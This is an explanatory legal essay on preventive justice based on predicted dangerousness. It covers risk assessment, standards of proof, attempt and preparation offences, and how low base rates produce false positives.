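# Judging people by predicted dangerousness in law

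## What it means to judge someone by predicted dangerousness

Criminal courts mostly decide whether someone did what a prosecutor alleges. In several settings, though, courts and other officials restrict people because of harm they expect them to cause. They refuse bail, lengthen a sentence, order someone into a hospital, or hold a prisoner after his sentence ends. The usual legal term for the justification is dangerousness. Most of the debate is about how well anyone can predict what a person will do, and whether even a good prediction is a fair reason to lock him up.

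Suppose a man plans to rob a shop, buys an imitation gun and watches the staff lock up. If police arrest him at this point, a court may have to decide whether his preparations already amount to attempted robbery, which depends partly on what he was about to do. If he instead robs the shop and is charged, officials may predict his future conduct at up to four stages. When deciding on bail, a judge in many places may consider whether he would commit another crime before the trial. At sentencing, a judge may read a score that ranks his chance of reoffending. Near the end of his term, a parole board may consider that chance again. For some prisoners (in the United States, chiefly those with sexual offences), a court may also order confinement past the end of the term because it predicts they would be dangerous if released.

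*Punishing Risk* (2018), a law-journal article on American sentencing, describes much the same stages of a defendant's case and adds others in between, where officials may also use predictive data to choose his prison and the programmes he must complete. *A Jurisprudence of Dangerousness* covers a wider range, from police stops to executions. It also notes that there is no general theory of preventive detention, meaning confinement whose stated purpose is to prevent future harm, not to punish a past act.

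### The four parts of a prediction

Calling the robber dangerous leaves out most of what a court needs to know. *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory* (Jellema, 2025) cites a fuller account of risk by the American legal scholar Christopher Slobogin, which has four parts: a particular kind of offence, its probability, a period of time, and the condition that nobody intervenes. For example, the robber might have a 60% chance of committing a violent offence within two years if the prison releases him without supervision. The figure would be higher if it counted any new arrest instead of violence, and lower if it covered only the few months before a trial. The condition about intervention matters because a probation officer, a treatment programme or an electronic tag may lower the risk. A judge who has heard only the figure for unsupervised release therefore cannot tell whether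 prison is necessary. Slobogin would allow detention only where no milder measure reduces the risk to an acceptable level.

A finding of dangerousness is a legal conclusion that a person is likely enough to cause serious harm in future to justify restricting him now. Even a complete statement of risk does not settle this, because statistics cannot determine whether a probability of, say, 60% is high enough. That depends on how a society weighs a victim's injury against a prisoner's liberty. An expert who reports only that a man is "high risk" has already made part of that judgment, often without the court noticing.

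Some laws have defined dangerousness very loosely. Cuba's criminal code long defined the "dangerous state" as a special proclivity to commit crimes, shown by conduct contrary to socialist morality, without specifying a harm, a probability or a period. The state could impose up to four years of re-education on anyone who met this definition. Definitions elsewhere are tighter, but Bijlsma and De Vries (2022), in *The elusive concept of dangerousness*, reviewed the legal scholarship and found no fully developed theory of the concept. They identified five aspects of it on which scholars' views diverge widely.

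### Blame, evidence and restraint

If a psychologist is right, before the robbery, that the man would rob someone given the chance, then he has an unrealised disposition, which is a tendency he has not yet acted on. Other people might use that fact in three quite different ways.

People might blame someone for his bad character, but criminal law generally does not, because it bases punishment on desert, meaning what a person deserves for what he has done. In the classical European model that de Jong and Kelk describe, a deserved punishment matches the seriousness of the crime and the offender's culpability. By this standard, someone who has committed no crime deserves no punishment, however bad his character.

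Prosecutors might use a person's disposition as evidence of a past act. If someone robs a shop and no witness sees his face, the prosecutor would like to tell the jury that the defendant has a disposition to rob. The jury would still be deciding whether he committed this robbery, with his disposition as a clue. American federal courts generally bar this inference from character to act, with exceptions, because jurors may give it too much weight. Carvalho observes in *The Dangerous Essence of Criminal Law* that prosecutors still often rely on images of dangerousness to persuade juries of guilt.

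They might instead restrain him, which need not involve blame. A court can order a patient into hospital without thinking him at fault for anything. The objection that he has not done anything yet is therefore decisive against blaming him, but it does not settle whether he may be restrained. That also depends on how often the forecast is wrong and what the state owes a person it confines for other people's benefit.

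Actual sentences mix these uses. In *R. v. Lyons* (1987), Canada's Supreme Court upheld indefinite sentences for dangerous offenders, reasoning that the offender was being punished for the crime he had committed and not for what he might do. That is true of the conviction, but the prediction of dangerousness turned a fixed term into an open-ended one.

Punishment can also justify a long sentence when prevention does not, and vice versa. A woman who killed a violent husband may deserve a long sentence but pose almost no risk to anyone else, while a young man who has committed several street robberies may deserve a shorter sentence but pose a far greater risk. Robinson (2001) argued in *Punishing Dangerousness* that American criminal justice had been shifting from punishing past crimes to detaining dangerous people, while keeping the language of punishment. His examples included "three strikes"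 laws, which authorise life sentences for repeat offenders. He accepted the aim of preventing crime but argued that presenting prevention as punishment corrupts criminal justice and makes detention costly and ineffective.

Slobogin (2021) would keep both aims inside one sentence: the offender's desert fixes a range, and his risk settles where in the range he falls. This caps what a prediction can cost him, though if the ranges are wide the prediction will still do most of the work. (Whether a given restriction counts as punishment at all is a separate constitutional question, and it arises most sharply over detention before trial.)

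### Clinical and actuarial prediction

Clinical prediction is an expert's judgment of risk, made without a fixed scoring rule. A psychiatrist interviews the robber, reads his file and gives an opinion. Actuarial risk assessment replaces the opinion with a rule. Researchers collect records on many offenders, find which characteristics were associated with recidivism (reoffending, usually measured by a new arrest or conviction within a set period), and assign points to each. The robber's total puts him in a group, and that group's past rate of recidivism serves as his forecast. The Bureau of Justice Assistance's *What We Mean by Risk*, a guide from the US Justice Department, compares the method to car insurance, where companies set premiums by characteristics such as age and driving record.

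Judging people by predicted dangerousness is uncomfortable because a court is deciding about one man, whereas an insurer needs to be right only on average, over thousands of drivers. Jellema reports that Slobogin would therefore have experts testify only that the offender's score resembles those of a group in earlier research, and that a given percentage of that group offended.

Scored instruments are generally thought more accurate than the "seat-of-the-pants" assessments of judges, parole boards and police officers, according to Slobogin in *Principles of Risk Assessment*. But a more accurate instrument can still be wrong about a great many people. Scoring also does not remove human judgment, because an instrument's designers decide which mistakes to avoid. Jellema gives the example of the Harm Assessment Risk Tool, a British police instrument whose developers treated underestimating risk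 as a more serious error than overestimating it.

### Standards of proof

A standard of proof is how confident a judge or jury must be before deciding against someone. American law has three. In an ordinary lawsuit over money, the claimant wins if the claim is more likely true than not, a standard called preponderance of the evidence. Some civil cases, such as those about fraud, require clear and convincing evidence, which is a higher standard. A criminal conviction requires the highest, proof beyond reasonable doubt. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court explained that the three standards divide the risk of error differently. The two parties in a dispute over money share that risk about equally, while in a criminal trial society takes on almost all of it.

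Addington v. Texas concerned civil commitment, which is court-ordered confinement outside the criminal law, usually based on mental disorder plus dangerousness. Frank O'Neal Addington had been in and out of Texas mental hospitals for years when police arrested him in December 1975 on a charge of threatening his mother, and she petitioned for his indefinite commitment. Two psychiatrists testified that he suffered from psychotic schizophrenia and was probably dangerous. Addington admitted that he was mentally ill and did not contest the incidents the state described, but he disputed the conclusion that he was probably dangerous.

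The Court set clear and convincing evidence as the minimum standard for commitment. It held that a preponderance was too little because a person facing indefinite confinement has more to lose than the state does. It also held that the Constitution does not require proof beyond reasonable doubt. The justices reasoned that this standard works in criminal trials because it addresses "specific, knowable facts" there, and they doubted whether a state could ever prove to that level that someone is both mentally ill and likely to be dangerous. They added that doctors and relatives would keep watch over the patient and could correct a mistaken commitment, and that an ill person left untreated is not wholly free.

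So the Court treated the uncertainty of prediction as a reason to require less proof, whereas an earlier federal appeals decision, *In Re John Ballay*, had treated it as a reason to require more. *Ballay* seems stronger where protection is the only purpose of confinement. *Addington* relied heavily on treatment, and noted in a footnote that Texas confined patients only to treat them and had to release them once they were no longer dangerous. Without treatment, a wrongful commitment harms a person about as much as a wrongful conviction would. Eight states had also written the criminal standard into their commitment statutes by then, which is hard to reconcile with the fear that no state could meet it. The Court replied that states must be free to set different standards.

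The robber either held up the shop on Tuesday or did not, and a jury's doubt concerns the evidence. Proving what he will do raises a further difficulty because the claim is itself a probability. A court must settle both how likely the harm is and how sure it must be of that likelihood. Jellema recounts that John Monahan and David Wexler drew this distinction in 1978 and found commitment standards that required proof "beyond a reasonable doubt" that a person was "likely" to do substantial harm.

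It is not obvious what such a rule requires. Monahan and Wexler thought the state should prove the facts that place someone in a risk group, such as his age, diagnosis and record. The law professor Fredrick Vars read the rule statistically, as requiring 90% confidence that the true risk is at least 50%. He calculated that, for one real instrument, this means a predicted risk of 65% or more. Slobogin instead multiplies 51% by 90% and concludes that about 45% of the person's risk group must go on to offend, which is less than an even chance. He has called the two-level standard a possible "sleight of hand", because the strict wording applies to confidence in the estimate while the risk itself may be modest. In an abstract that Blackman (2012) posted, Vars asked whether even a 1% chance of a future crime could count as clear and convincing evidence of dangerousness.

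How high should the required probability be? Decision theorists answer by comparing the costs of the two possible mistakes. A false positive is a person judged dangerous who would not have done the harm; a false negative is a person left free who goes on to do it. In a formula that John Kaplan proposed in 1967 for criminal trials, where the corresponding mistakes are convicting the innocent and acquitting the guilty, the threshold is:

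1 / (1 + cost of a false negative / cost of a false positive)

If convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than acquitting a guilty one, Kaplan's formula sets the threshold for conviction at 91%. People disagree widely about how to weigh the two errors in prevention. Nicholas Scurich and Richard John asked former patients and psychiatrists about restraints in psychiatric hospitals. The median former patient thought one unnecessary use was as bad as 141 failures to restrain someone who needed it, while the median psychiatrist thought one such failure was as bad as seven unnecessary uses. By the same formula, the threshold for restraint is above 99% using the patients' answer and about 12% using the psychiatrists'.

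Kaplan's formula also leaves out correct decisions, though in prevention these do harm too. A dangerous man who has done nothing further loses his liberty for the public's benefit even when the forecast is right, whereas a guilty man deserves his punishment, at least in theory. Laurence Tribe's later version therefore includes all four outcomes. In its simplified form, the threshold is A / (A + B), where A is how much better it is to leave a harmless person free than to detain him, and B is how much better it is to detain a dangerous person than to leave him free.

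Jellema tries this on an imaginary two-year detention for repeat violent offenders. He first scores a false negative at −1, a false positive at −0.1, a correct detention at −0.05 and a correct release at 0. This gives a threshold of roughly 10%, which he finds far too low. He then changes the false positive to −0.7 and the correct detention to −0.35, which raises the threshold to about 52%. The exercise is useful because it opens the assumptions to criticism, but it cannot show that 50% is right, since he adjusted the inputs until the answer seemed reasonable. Judges' own thresholds vary widely, ranging from 1% to 56% for short-term commitment in a 2003 study by Monahan and Eric Silver.

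### A short history

Preventive detention is older than the United States, although Klein and Wittes (2011), in *Preventive Detention in American Theory and Practice*, call the belief that it runs counter to American values and law "something of an article of faith". English justices of the peace could demand sureties for good behaviour from a person they suspected of future trouble, meaning other people who pledged money they would lose if he misbehaved. He could go to jail if he found nobody. William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century jurist, defended this as preventive justice, requiring only probable suspicion that a crime was intended or likely.

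According to de Jong and Kelk, the model of proportionate, backward-looking punishment prevailed well into the nineteenth century. Legislators then began to single out repeat offenders as a class. Under Britain's Habitual Criminals Act of 1869, people with repeated convictions could face years of police supervision after release.

American researchers first proposed statistical risk assessment in the 1920s. They meant it for parole decisions under indeterminate sentences, which have no fixed end and make release depend on a later judgment of risk. *Eugenic Criminology and the Birth of Predictive Algorithms in Criminal Justice* ties the preventive confinement of that era to the belief that certain kinds of people were defective, and points out that confinement also kept them from having children. From the 1930s, states passed "sexual psychopath" laws that diverted some sex offenders from ordinary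 prison terms. Under Maryland's "defective delinquency" law, men already serving fixed sentences went to the Patuxent Institution for an indeterminate period instead. Some of them challenged the law before the U.S. Supreme Court in a 1972 case, arguing among other things that the state should have to prove its case beyond reasonable doubt. The Court dismissed the case without deciding that question.

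Dangerousness became the usual test for psychiatric commitment at about the same time. California adopted the words "dangerous to self or others" in 1969, and most states copied them, according to *Probability, Danger, and Coercion*. Scored instruments spread through criminal justice from the 1990s. One of them, Static-99, is a ten-item scale for sex offenders that appeared in 1999. Parole boards had already used statistical prediction for decades. Its use in sentencing came later, and in 2018 *Punishing Risk* described this practice as gaining popularity.

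## Attempts, plans and possession as crimes

A man who has bought an imitation gun and watched shop staff lock up has taken nothing and hurt nobody. The state can still prosecute him for an inchoate offence, which is a crime that is complete before the intended harm occurs. For attempt, the most familiar inchoate offence, a prosecutor has to prove what he intended at the time and what he did about it, but doesn't have to forecast anything. Legislatures have also created offences that apply much earlier in a plan, and the earlier they apply, the more a conviction depends on a belief about what the defendant would have done next.

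### Intent

An attempt consists of an intention to commit a particular crime and an act that goes far enough towards it. The rule on intention is stricter than for many completed crimes. In England, someone who kills while meaning only to cause serious injury is guilty of murder. If the victim survives, the attacker is not guilty of attempted murder, because that requires an intention to kill. In *R v Whybrow* (1951), where a man was accused of wiring a soap dish to electrocute his wife in the bath, Lord Goddard explained that intention is the principal ingredient of an attempt. Without it, the act is often not a crime. A man standing opposite a shop at closing time, for example, may be planning a robbery or waiting for a friend who works there.

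### How far the act must go

Intention alone is never enough for a conviction, and courts have differed widely on what a person must also have done. In 1920s New York, Charles Rizzo and three other men set out by car to rob Charles Rao, who was due to carry a payroll of about $1,200 from the bank. Two of the four had guns. They drove to the bank and then to several building sites without finding him, and two police officers who had been following them arrested all four. A trial court convicted them of attempted robbery.

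In *People v. Rizzo*, New York's highest court reversed Rizzo's conviction. Judge Crane (1927) had no doubt that Rizzo meant to commit robbery if he got the chance, but held that an attempt must come so near to the crime that "in all reasonable probability" it would have happened "but for timely interference". Borrowing a phrase from Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, he required "dangerous proximity to success". The four men did not meet that test because they had not found the person they planned to rob, just as a burglar would not meet it while still looking for the building he planned to break into.

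Crane opened his opinion by congratulating the police on preventing a serious crime, though the court reversed Rizzo's conviction. Rizzo's three companions had not appealed, so their convictions on the same evidence stood, and the court could only suggest that the district attorney take their cases to the governor. In *People v. Gormley*, a lower New York court said that, if not for *Rizzo*, it would have upheld without hesitation a conviction for attempted robbery on somewhat similar facts.

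English law uses a different test. Under the Criminal Attempts Act 1981, a person who intends a crime is guilty of attempting it once he does an act that is "more than merely preparatory" to committing it. The Court of Appeal has often read those words narrowly, although they could cover acts well before the last moment. In *R v Geddes* (1996), a teacher had found a man in the boys' lavatories of a school where he had no business. His rucksack, left in some bushes, contained a large kitchen knife, rope and masking tape. A jury convicted him of attempted false imprisonment. Lord Bingham saw little room for doubt about the man's intention, but the court quashed the conviction. The question, he said, was whether the man had actually tried to commit the offence or had only got ready and equipped himself to do so. The court held that he had only got ready, because he had not approached any pupil.

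The Model Penal Code allows conviction for an attempt at an earlier stage. The American Law Institute published this set of model criminal laws in 1962, and many states have since drawn on it. The Code requires a "substantial step" towards the crime, and the step must strongly corroborate the person's criminal purpose. Crane had measured how much Rizzo still had to do, whereas a court using the Code looks at what a defendant has already done. The Code lists conduct that may be enough, including lying in wait, searching for the intended victim and scouting the place where the crime is to happen. If such conduct strongly corroborates the purpose, a judge may not rule it insufficient as a matter of law. Under the Code, the evidence of Rizzo's drive around the Bronx and of Geddes's rucksack would probably have gone to a jury.

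Suppose the shop robber carries on with his plan. The police could arrest him at any point, and they can prove his intention, perhaps from messages on his phone.

| Point of arrest | Dangerous proximity | More than merely preparatory | Substantial step |
|---|---|---|---|
| He buys the imitation gun | No attempt | No attempt | Probably no attempt |
| He watches the staff lock up | No attempt | No attempt | A jury could convict |
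| He waits across the street the next evening with the gun in his bag | Probably no attempt | Probably no attempt | A jury could convict |
| He is a yard from the door, gun in pocket | Arguably an attempt | Probably no attempt | A jury could convict |
| He points the gun at the cashier | Attempt | Attempt | Attempt |

The English case on the man at the door is *R v Campbell* (1991). Police arrested Campbell about a yard from a post office, carrying an imitation gun and a threatening note, and the Court of Appeal quashed his conviction for attempted robbery because he had not gone inside. The New York rule may be harsher at that point, since the cashier and the money are just behind the door and little except an arrest would prevent the robbery.

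A late threshold gives the robber time to reconsider and leaves the jury less to guess. But it forces the police either to arrest early and risk losing the case or to wait and risk the cashier's life. The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, proposed a separate offence of criminal preparation in 2007, partly because of cases like *Geddes*, but dropped the idea two years later.

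Legislatures also disagree about how severely to punish an attempt compared with the completed crime. New York's grading rules, which Open Casebook's *Attempt* reprints, put most attempts one class below the completed crime. In England, the maximum sentence is generally the same for both.

### Conspiracy and possession

Rizzo and his companions would have found a conspiracy charge harder to escape. Conspiracy is an agreement to commit a crime, and in England the agreement alone is enough for the offence. American federal law usually also requires an "overt act" by one of the conspirators, but a telephone call can count. The four men had met that requirement once they drove off to look for Rao.

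Conspiracy law can make two people guilty at a point where one person acting alone would not be. In *Callanan v. United States* (1961), Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that people acting together are more likely to succeed in a crime and less likely to turn back. This is a prediction about groups in general. A court can convict two conspirators without finding that it was true of them, even though they may have been more hesitant together than either would have been alone.

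Possession offences require no plan. Crane pointed out that two of the four men had been carrying pistols illegally and could be convicted of that whatever happened to the robbery charge. Possession is not obviously an act, but the Model Penal Code treats it as one if the person knowingly obtained the thing or knew he had it for long enough to get rid of it.

Some of these offences require a harmful intention. England's Firearms Act 1968, for example, makes it a serious crime to possess a gun with intent to endanger life. Others can be committed without such an intention, as in *R v Deyemi and Edwards* (2007), where the Court of Appeal upheld the convictions of two men for possessing an electric stun device that they said they thought was a torch. In a 2011 article, the legal scholar Andrew Ashworth criticised possession offences based on risk alone as unfair. When Parliament bans such a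 device outright, it makes the prediction of danger for everyone who might possess one, and the court decides only whether the defendant had it.

### Preparing an act of terrorism

Under section 5 of the Terrorism Act 2006, a person commits an offence if he intends to commit acts of terrorism, or to help someone else commit them, and engages in "any conduct in preparation" for doing so. The required intention is demanding, but the conduct can come very early and may be as ordinary as booking a flight or buying a rucksack. He need not have chosen a target or a date, and he can be acting alone. The maximum sentence is life imprisonment. If a similar offence covered robbery, the man in the example would have been guilty on the day he bought the imitation gun.

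Prosecutors value the offence. Sir David Omand, a former head of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, told MPs that it had been "extremely helpful" (Parallel Parliament, *National Security Bill (First sitting) Debate*, 2022). He supported a similar offence for people who prepare sabotage or espionage for a foreign state because, in the digital age, someone can fully prepare an attack without yet launching it.

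When the act is so slight, nearly everything depends on proving the intention, which for terrorism includes a purpose of advancing a political, religious, racial or ideological cause. Jonathan Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2025), describes how investigators search phones and browsing histories for "mindset material", which the suspect has downloaded, viewed or shared. He calls the step from this material to a person's purpose "something of an inferential jump". Someone who reads about famous terrorist murders may be more interested in the gore than the cause. Hall considers the inference safer if the person has shared the material or commented on it. Even building a bomb is weaker evidence than it used to be that someone is pursuing such a cause, because anyone can now find the instructions online.

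The evidence against someone arrested early may be mostly what they have read. The prosecution in *Rizzo* lost even though it had evidence that armed men were searching for their intended victim.

### Planning mass killing without a cause

The rule about causes left a gap that became a political issue after a teenager, Axel Rudakubana, murdered three girls at a dance class in Southport in July 2024. According to BBC News' *New criminal offence to target violence-obsessed suspects earlier*, even if police had discovered beforehand that he was researching a target, they could not have charged him with a serious offence, because he had no ideological motive. Conspiracy would not have applied either, because he was acting alone.

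Hall reviewed the law in early 2025 and concluded that prosecutors could bring no charge if police raided a house and found "careful handwritten but uncommunicated plans" for a massacre, as BBC News' *New law needed for Southport-type attacks, says terror watchdog* reported. He recommended that the government consider an offence, modelled on section 5, for anyone who intends to kill two or more people and does anything to prepare. Nation.Cymru reported that he proposed a maximum sentence of life imprisonment.

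He opposed the alternative of widening the definition of terrorism to include extreme violence, warning that it would risk "major false positives", meaning prosecutions of people who were not terrorists on any sensible view. For instance, people who swap violent footage from wars might be liable for encouraging terrorism. The government accepted both conclusions in a statement recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 13th March 2025* (2025). In July 2025 the Home Secretary, Yvette Cooper, announced that the government would create the offence.

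A year later the offence was still only a proposal. UK Government's *The King's Speech 2026 background briefing notes* (2026), published in May, include it in a forthcoming National Security Bill. Members of the House of Lords were still waiting for that bill at the end of June, as Westminster Brief's *National Security (State Threats) Bill* shows. They were debating a separate bill about people who act for hostile foreign powers, which came into force as an Act in July, according to Jarvis (2026), in *Security Minister's speech at the International Security Expo*. There was also a change in government over the summer, as Ghazi (2026) noted in *What is Before Parliament?*. UK Government's *Crime and Policing Act 2026* did create a narrower offence of possessing a bladed article with intent to use unlawful violence, which could cover a knife bought for a massacre but not plans written in a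 notebook.

A bill that Queensland's parliament debated in March 2026 would make it a crime to prepare or plan an attack likely to cause death or grievous bodily harm. Supporting the bill in the speech *Fighting Antisemitism and Keeping Guns Out of the Hands of Terrorists*, Doolan (2026) called this "proactive lawmaking" that would let police stop terrorists before they strike.

The hard cases will be people who write about killing and never do it. Between April 2024 and March 2025, teachers, police officers and others made 469 referrals to Prevent, the British counter-radicalisation programme, over a fascination with extreme violence or mass casualty attacks and no other ideology. In the King's Speech notes, the government promises safeguards so that the new offence applies only to people "who pose a genuine risk to the public". Applying that test requires a prediction of dangerousness,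 and the notes do not specify who would make it. The jury will have to do so if genuine risk becomes part of the offence, but if the test only guides prosecutors' choice of cases, nobody will test the prediction in court.

### Impossible attempts and changes of heart

Legal theorists have long disagreed about why someone who has caused no harm should be punished. Subjectivists base punishment on what the person chose to do. If two people each try to shoot an enemy and one gun jams, they made the same choice, and on this view luck should not affect how much either is to blame. Objectivists also require something to have happened in the world. Some require a real danger, while Antony Duff, a philosopher of criminal law, requires an attack on an interest that the law protects.

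Subjectivists give different reasons, however. Herbert Wechsler and two colleagues, explaining the Model Penal Code's provisions in 1961, wrote that a person who tries to commit a crime shows a disposition towards such conduct on other occasions. They treated an attempt partly as a sign that the person was dangerous. This argument relies much more on prediction than the one about equal blame, although both lead to an early threshold for criminal liability.

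Impossible attempts are awkward for both camps. In *R v Shivpuri* (1986), a man had dealt with a package that he believed contained heroin or cannabis, but it held a harmless vegetable powder. The House of Lords, then the highest British court, upheld his conviction for an attempted drug offence. It overruled its own decision from the previous year, *Anderton v Ryan*, which had cleared a woman who bought a video recorder believing it was stolen. The 1981 Act had already provided that a person could be guilty of an attempt even if the facts made the crime impossible.

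Subjectivists can easily accept *Shivpuri*, since the man chose to deal in drugs. An objectivist who requires danger has more trouble accepting it, because the powder could not have hurt anyone. She might reply that danger depends on how things looked to a reasonable onlooker at the time. But the onlooker would be alarmed only if he did not know what was in the package, so the answer depends on how much knowledge she attributes to him.

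Subjectivists, who judge attempts by intent, have difficulty with the man who sticks pins in a doll believing that this will kill his neighbour. He intends to kill as much as a poisoner does. The Model Penal Code allows a court to reduce the charge, or in extreme cases dismiss it, when the conduct is so unlikely to work that neither it nor the person presents a public danger. This is sensible, but it makes a person's liability depend partly on his dangerousness.

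The two theories also differ on whether a change of heart should matter. In England, abandoning the crime is no defence once the act has gone far enough to count as an attempt, though it may reduce the sentence. The objectivist can defend this rule because stopping later does not undo an attack or a danger. The Code allows a defence if the person gives up completely and voluntarily. The robber waiting across the street is not guilty of attempt if he goes home out of shame, but he may be if he leaves because a police car has pulled up.

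A strict subjectivist who cares only about the choice should find this defence odd, since the robber had already chosen. It makes more sense if the purpose of punishing him is to prevent what he might do next. Shame is a reason to think he is no longer a threat, whereas fear of one police car suggests that he will come back on another evening. The defence also gives someone who is already guilty under an early threshold more reason to stop. Section 5 contains no such defence, so a man who buys materials for an attack and then throws them away in disgust has still committed the offence.

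### Robinson and Powell

A flight booking can be enough of an act, but a legislature still needs to require some act, partly because of the United States Constitution. California once made it a crime to "be addicted to the use of narcotics", with a minimum of 90 days in jail. A Los Angeles jury convicted Lawrence Robinson after police officers testified about needle marks on his arms. The judge had told the jurors that they could convict him for his status as an addict, without agreeing that he had used drugs in the city.

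In *Robinson v. California* (1962), the Supreme Court held that punishing someone for being addicted to narcotics was cruel and unusual. Justice Potter Stewart compared addiction to an illness and wrote that even one day in prison would be too much for the "crime" of having a common cold. He also objected that an addict would be guilty at all times until he reformed, even if he had never used drugs in the state. Justice John Harlan agreed with the result because he understood addiction as a compelling propensity to use narcotics, which meant the jury had been free to punish a bare desire to commit a crime. On Harlan's reasoning, no state could make it a crime merely to have a disposition to violence without acting on it.

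The ruling soon turned out to require little. Leroy Powell, an alcoholic with many convictions for public drunkenness, argued that he could not help being drunk in public, so fining him punished his condition. In *Powell v. Texas* (1968), the Court rejected this argument by five votes to four. Justice Thurgood Marshall, writing for four of the five, reasoned that Texas had punished Powell for going out in public while drunk on a particular occasion. The fifth, Justice Byron White, thought that a person who cannot resist drinking perhaps should not be punished for it, but found no proof that Powell had been unable to stay off the streets. In *City of Grants Pass v. Johnson* (2024), the Court followed Marshall's narrow reading of the earlier ruling when it allowed a city to punish homeless people for camping on public land.

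*Robinson* prevents a legislature from making dangerousness itself a crime, but a legislature can avoid this limit by requiring a small act as well. The decision also does not prevent confinement outside the criminal law. Stewart wrote that a state could require addicts to undergo treatment, with involuntary confinement if necessary.

### A choice or a forecast?

Suppose a defendant could prove that he would have lost his nerve before completing the crime. If an inchoate offence punishes a choice he had already made, the proof should make no difference to his guilt, but if it punishes him for what he was going to do, he should go free.

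The proof is irrelevant to the robber pointing a gun at a cashier, because he has already threatened someone and a jury can condemn that without predicting what he would do next. Crane's rule in *Rizzo* is less clear-cut, because it refers to what would probably have happened if the police had not interfered. Still, he applied it by looking at where the victim and the money were, without speculating about the men's resolve. Strict possession offences depend most on prediction. The men with the stun device made no choice to harm anyone, so the main reason for convicting them is a general prediction about such weapons.

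Preparation offences are the most difficult. In law they punish an intention the person already has, whether or not he would have carried it out. When the planned attack is months away, however, it is hard to separate his intention from the likelihood that he would have acted on it. The same diary, searches and purchases are evidence of both, and proof that he would have lost his nerve might also suggest that he never really intended to kill. A jury frightened by the diary may convict him because it thinks he was likely to kill, while believing that it is convicting him for his intention.

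Refusing to create such offences can leave people with less protection. Ferzan's *Preventive Justice and the Presumption of Innocence* describes the state as caught in a "Catch-22". Using criminal law against dangerous people may punish them before their conduct deserves it, while using civil law may avoid the protections a criminal defendant would have. Someone charged with preparing a massacre gets a trial, where the prosecution must prove his intention and some act beyond reasonable doubt. Someone detained under civil law may get neither the trial nor that standard of proof. That is a good reason to prefer a preparation offence to detention, provided that courts insist on an act that would be hard to explain without the plan. Buying a knife and visiting the school at night would meet that condition, but a notebook alone would not, because people write down things they will never do.

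## Base rates and false positives

Only a small minority of people who seem threatening will commit serious violence. For example, far more people write about killing than ever kill anyone. Statisticians call the share of a group that will commit the predicted act its base rate. When the base rate is low, even a very accurate test picks out mostly harmless people, and a court that relies on the test will confine them.

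### Why accurate tests pick out harmless people

A test's sensitivity is the share of dangerous people it picks out, and its specificity is the share of harmless people it clears. A judge deciding whether to confine someone needs a different figure, the test's positive predictive value (PPV), which is the share of the people it picks out who would really do the harm.

PPV depends on the base rate as well as on the test. In any group, the people whom the test rightly picks out make up a share equal to sensitivity × base rate. Harmless people make up 1 − base rate of the group, and the test wrongly picks out 1 − specificity of them. Dividing the correct positive results by all the positive results gives:

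PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

Livermore, Malmquist and Meehl (1968), in *On the Justifications for Civil Commitment*, applied this reasoning to the confinement of mentally ill people. They supposed that one person in a thousand will kill, and that a test correctly classifies 95% of killers and 95% of everyone else. Out of 100,000 people, 100 will kill, and the test identifies 95 of them. It also wrongly identifies 4,995 of the other 99,900 as killers. A state that confined everyone with a positive result would hold 5,090 people, fewer than 2% of whom would have killed. That is about 53 people who would not have killed for each one who would, though the article gives the figure as 54.

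The test sounds better than this because it classifies 95% of the 100,000 people correctly, but nearly all of those people are harmless. An official who declared everybody harmless would be right 99.9% of the time and catch no killers.

The result changes greatly if the harm is more common. The table shows the results of testing 100,000 people at three base rates. The last column gives the PPV of a weaker test, which correctly classifies 70% of dangerous people and 70% of harmless people. Its accuracy is closer to that of the instruments courts and hospitals use.

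| Base rate | Dangerous people picked out (95% test) | Harmless people picked out (95% test) | PPV (95% test) | PPV (70% test) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 95 | 4,995 | 2% | 0.2% |
| 10% | 9,500 | 4,500 | 68% | 21% |
| 40% | 38,000 | 3,000 | 93% | 61% |

At a base rate of 10%, about a third of the people the 95% test picks out are harmless, and at 40% only about one in fourteen is. With the 70% test, about four in ten of the people picked out are harmless even at a base rate of 40%.

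### How likely is likely enough?

Suppose a judge wants to keep the expected cost of mistakes as low as possible. Let p be the probability that a man will commit serious violence if she releases him, C_FN the cost of a false negative and C_FP the cost of a false positive. Releasing him has an expected cost of p × C_FN, and detaining him has an expected cost of (1 − p) × C_FP. Detention is the less costly choice when p × C_FN is greater than (1 − p) × C_FP, which rearranges to:

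p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

This is Kaplan's formula for criminal trials, written differently. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the judge should detain anyone whose risk is above 50%. Livermore and colleagues appealed to the maxim that it is better for ten guilty men to go free than for one innocent man to suffer, which corresponds to Kaplan's 91% threshold. At that threshold, their imaginary test would be good enough only if the base rate were at least about 35%, so it would pass at 40% but not at 10%. If the two mistakes were equally bad, a base rate of 5% would be enough.

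Confining all 5,090 people makes sense only to someone who thinks a killing is at least 53 times as bad as a wrongful confinement. Livermore and colleagues thought this was clearly unjustifiable. That is less clear for a week's confinement than for a lifetime's, because a false positive does much less harm if the person is soon released.

A tiny risk can be enough to justify a trivial restriction. Miller and Morris (1987), in *Predictions of Dangerousness*, gave the example of a 1983 National Rifle Association meeting where everyone who came to hear President Reagan had to walk through a metal detector. They guessed that the chance of an assassination attempt was one in a hundred million and still thought the check was reasonable.

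Scholars disagree about whether confining harmless people for a long time is worse than releasing dangerous ones. Meyerson (2009), in *Risks, Rights, Statistics and Compulsory Measures*, considers it worse, while Alexander Brooks, whom she criticises, takes the opposite view. Others refuse to weigh the two mistakes against each other because they believe the state owes justice to each person separately.

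### Looking for a higher base rate

An obvious remedy is to test only people who are already more likely to be violent. Livermore and colleagues considered this for people with paranoia, assuming for the sake of argument that they were five times as likely to kill as anyone else. Their risk would then be one in 200, so a state that confined them all would hold 199 people who would never kill for each one who would. Using the 95% test to choose whom to confine would still leave about ten people who would not kill for each one who would.

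Even among convicted offenders, predictions of violence can produce far more false positives than correct identifications. The legal scholar Andrew von Hirsch's *Prediction of Criminal Conduct and Preventive Confinement of Convicted Persons* (1972) describes a study by Wenk and Robison that followed young offenders in California for 15 months after their release. Nearly a quarter had a known history of violence, but only 2.4% of the whole group returned to custody for a violent offence. A psychologist estimated that an index based on the group's records could identify about half of that 2.4%, with eight false positives for each correct identification. By those figures, the index would have cleared about 90% of the other youths, so the high proportion of false positives was mostly due to the low base rate.

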